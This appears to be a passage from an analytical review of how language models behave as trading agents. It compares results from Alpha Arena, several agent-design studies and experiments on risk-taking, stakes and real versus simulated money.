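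The exit plans may also have made the trading steadier. Zhang and colleagues found in *AlphaForgeBench* that models often reversed their trading decisions from one step to the next, which they attribute partly to the models' lack of memory of earlier actions. The Alpha Arena models had no record of past decisions either, but their prompts included the exit plan for each open position. Claude kept its bitcoin position through 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours, and cited the plan when it decided to hold. Without the plan in its prompt, it might have appeared much less patient.

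### The same habits on American shares?

In November 2025 Nof1 began another season, with eight models and contracts tied to American technology shares and the Nasdaq index. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the season's four competitions. The basic one added news and memory. Of the other three, one included instructions to protect capital, one gave models their rivals' results, and one required high leverage in every trade. Each model had a separate $10,000 account for each competition, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000.

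Every model traded under every set of instructions, which is close to the crossed design that would have been useful for StockAgent. But each combination had only one run, so we can't separate a model's particular response to an instruction from chance. The available reports also don't give each model's long and short positions, or its position sizes, in each competition.

According to a Bloomberg story republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude mostly went long, Gemini would go short, and Qwen would use high leverage. All three habits match the first season. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, lists the same versions of Claude and Qwen as in the first season, but a newer Gemini model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's habit may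 therefore have persisted through a change of both model and market. However, these are the founder's general impressions, and he already knew what the models had done in the first season.

How often a model trades seems less stable. When the models could see their rivals' results in the second season, Qwen traded 1,418 times in about two weeks, compared with 43 times in the whole first season. Grok 4.20 traded 158 times under the same prompt. The first season's prompt had encouraged fewer positions, and the assets and information were also different, so the change in Qwen's trading could have several causes.

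Grok 4.20 was the most successful model, but its success depended heavily on one account. Sina reports that it gained 34.59% in the competition where it could see its rivals' results and averaged 12.11% across all four competitions, which means it averaged about 4.6% in the other three. We should expect at least one impressive result among 32 accounts even if no model has any skill.

Nof1 had not started the next season of Alpha Arena by 27 November 2026, according to Sina, and plans to use it mainly to test its own models. The competition has therefore not been repeated with the leading models of late 2026.

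### Agent design against backbone model

Nof1 gave every model in each competition the same software, so the results cannot show how much the software matters. *When Agents Trade* by Qian and colleagues varied both the model and the software, combining five models with four agent designs. Each combination traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether in August and September 2025, using simulated money at live prices. Once a day, each agent chose whether to buy, sell or hold each asset.

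The simplest design, InvestorAgent, used a single agent with a memory of past decisions. TradeAgent had several analysts debate before a trader decided. HedgeFundAgent combined advice from sixteen specialised agents, some modelled on famous investors. DeepFundAgent based its decisions on news, price patterns and a memory of its earlier portfolios.

Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the design mattered more than the backbone depends partly on HedgeFundAgent, whose results are suspicious. It lost exactly 29.15% on Tesla with every backbone, and its returns on the other three assets were also identical across backbones. Qian and colleagues say that its structure reduced the differences between models, but five models are very unlikely to agree on about 200 daily decisions each. More likely, the software determined the decisions whatever the model answered, or the published figures contain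 a copying error. In either case, these results are not evidence about the backbones' tendencies.

To check how much the conclusion depends on this design, we can split the variation in the published returns by design and backbone. With all four designs included, the choice of design explains 34 to 86% of the variation, depending on the asset, and the backbone explains 1 to 28%. The next table leaves out HedgeFundAgent.

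| Asset | Design (%) | Backbone (%) | Interaction and noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 51 | 10 | 40 |
| BioMarin | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| Bitcoin | 18 | 46 | 36 |
| Ether | 27 | 6 | 67 |

The design now explains more than the backbone does for only two of the four assets. On Tesla, TradeAgent lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so changing the backbone could make a large difference within one design. Each combination ran only once, so some of these differences are luck. The results do not support a general rule that the design matters more than the backbone.

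Even if the returns had been similar, the models could have traded very differently. With DeepFundAgent, GPT-4o lost 0.30% on bitcoin and Gemini 2.0 Flash made exactly 0%. GPT-4o's account had a yearly volatility of 24% and at one point was 8% below its peak. Gemini's account had no volatility, so Gemini never took a position in bitcoin.

*LiveOption* (2026) found similar differences in options trading. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. The options that agents chose typically had between 2.5 and 28 days left, depending on the agent, even though the instructions asked for at least a week. In a task with options that expire the day they are traded, the software's risk check rejected 7% of one agent's orders and 66% of another's. These measures can show differences in how agents trade even when their profits are the same.

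A model's tendencies can affect only the choices that the software leaves to it. In Alpha Arena the models chose their own leverage, and Qwen's positions were unusually large. In the system that Barton and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026, users set their agents' appetite for risk on a scale from 1 to 5, and each step raised leverage by about 0.4. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so most differences in leverage must have come from something other than the model. Typical leverage was five in both the calmest and the most turbulent markets. The users' settings had largely fixed the amount of risk, but a researcher who saw only the trades might have concluded that Qwen3.7-Plus was indifferent to volatility.

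Which instructions take priority also depends on the software. Barton and colleagues' two systems had the same sliders, and both let users describe a strategy in their own words. When the slider and the written strategy conflicted over how often to trade, the first system mostly followed the slider, while the second mostly followed the written strategy.

### Caution in rising markets

Longer tests suggest that some models hold too few shares when prices are rising. In Wang's masked test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 all earned less than a fund that tracks the S&P 500 in 2020, when the fund gained 17.2%, and in 2026, when it gained 12.1%. But in 2022 the fund lost 18.6%, far more than any of the models did. This looks like a steady preference for holding cash, which reduces both gains in a rising market and losses in a falling one. Results from rising years alone are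 therefore not enough to show that the models are too cautious.

A short instruction can change this preference considerably. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its portfolio in cash when the market was uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. The instruction reduced the share of the portfolio in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The portfolio's largest fall in value shrank by 9.4 points.

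*TrustTrade* (2026) reports a similar contrast between older models. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Grok 4 returned about 30% on average, with falls of about 12% from their peaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned less than 4% but fell by less than 2.5%. The paper describes the latter two as strongly risk-averse, though pessimistic forecasts could also explain their low returns. Because three of the four bolder models came from OpenAI, the comparison cannot show whether larger models are generally bolder.

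*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested two earlier agent designs, FinMem and FinAgent, on two decades of past prices. FinAgent was the more cautious, and with one selection of shares it became so conservative that it earned less than expected given its exposure to the market. Its behaviour changed with the shares it could trade, so a test on a few famous companies may give the wrong impression of how cautious an agent is.

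### Would a model trade differently if it knew the money was real?

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether the prompt describes the money as real or simulated, keeping the model and market the same. Alpha Arena cannot show whether that description changes how a model trades. A model can learn that money is real only from its prompt, and the account information that Nof1 prints lists balances and positions without identifying the money as real or simulated. The system prompt, which Nof1 had not published, might have included that detail.

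Using real money still made the contest more realistic, because the models had to pay real fees and find other traders to take the other side of their trades. Simulations often simplify these conditions. In Barton and colleagues' second system, most accounts used simulated money, and the software filled their orders at the current price, without the small losses that usually occur when an order moves the market. Such differences change a model's account balance, and the model can react to that change even if it does not know the cause.

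That system also included some real accounts, but Barton and colleagues analysed them together with the simulated ones. Comparing their two systems would not isolate the effect of real money either, because the one that used only real money also had different assets, fees and models. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest on American shares that began in November 2025, on the day Azhang announced the second Alpha Arena season. Each agent also had $10,000, but in simulated money. The two contests used different software and trading rules, so a difference in the results would not show the effect of real money.

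The closest experiment tested a model's economic choices with and without a description of payment in the prompt. Experimenters usually pay people according to their decisions so that people take the decisions seriously, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of payment in its prompts. Removing this description lowered a GPT model's score for consistent choices about risk by only 0.004, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. But a model could become much more cautious when it believes the money is real and still make perfectly consistent choices.

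The amount of money at stake may matter more than whether it is real. In the same experiments, a Qwen model's consistency score fell from 0.932 to 0.802 when the stakes rose from ten to a thousand times the original amount. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the newer models they tested became more cautious as the stakes rose. They warn that an investor might test a model with $1,000 and then trust it with their retirement savings, although its behaviour with the small sum may not predict its behaviour with the large one.
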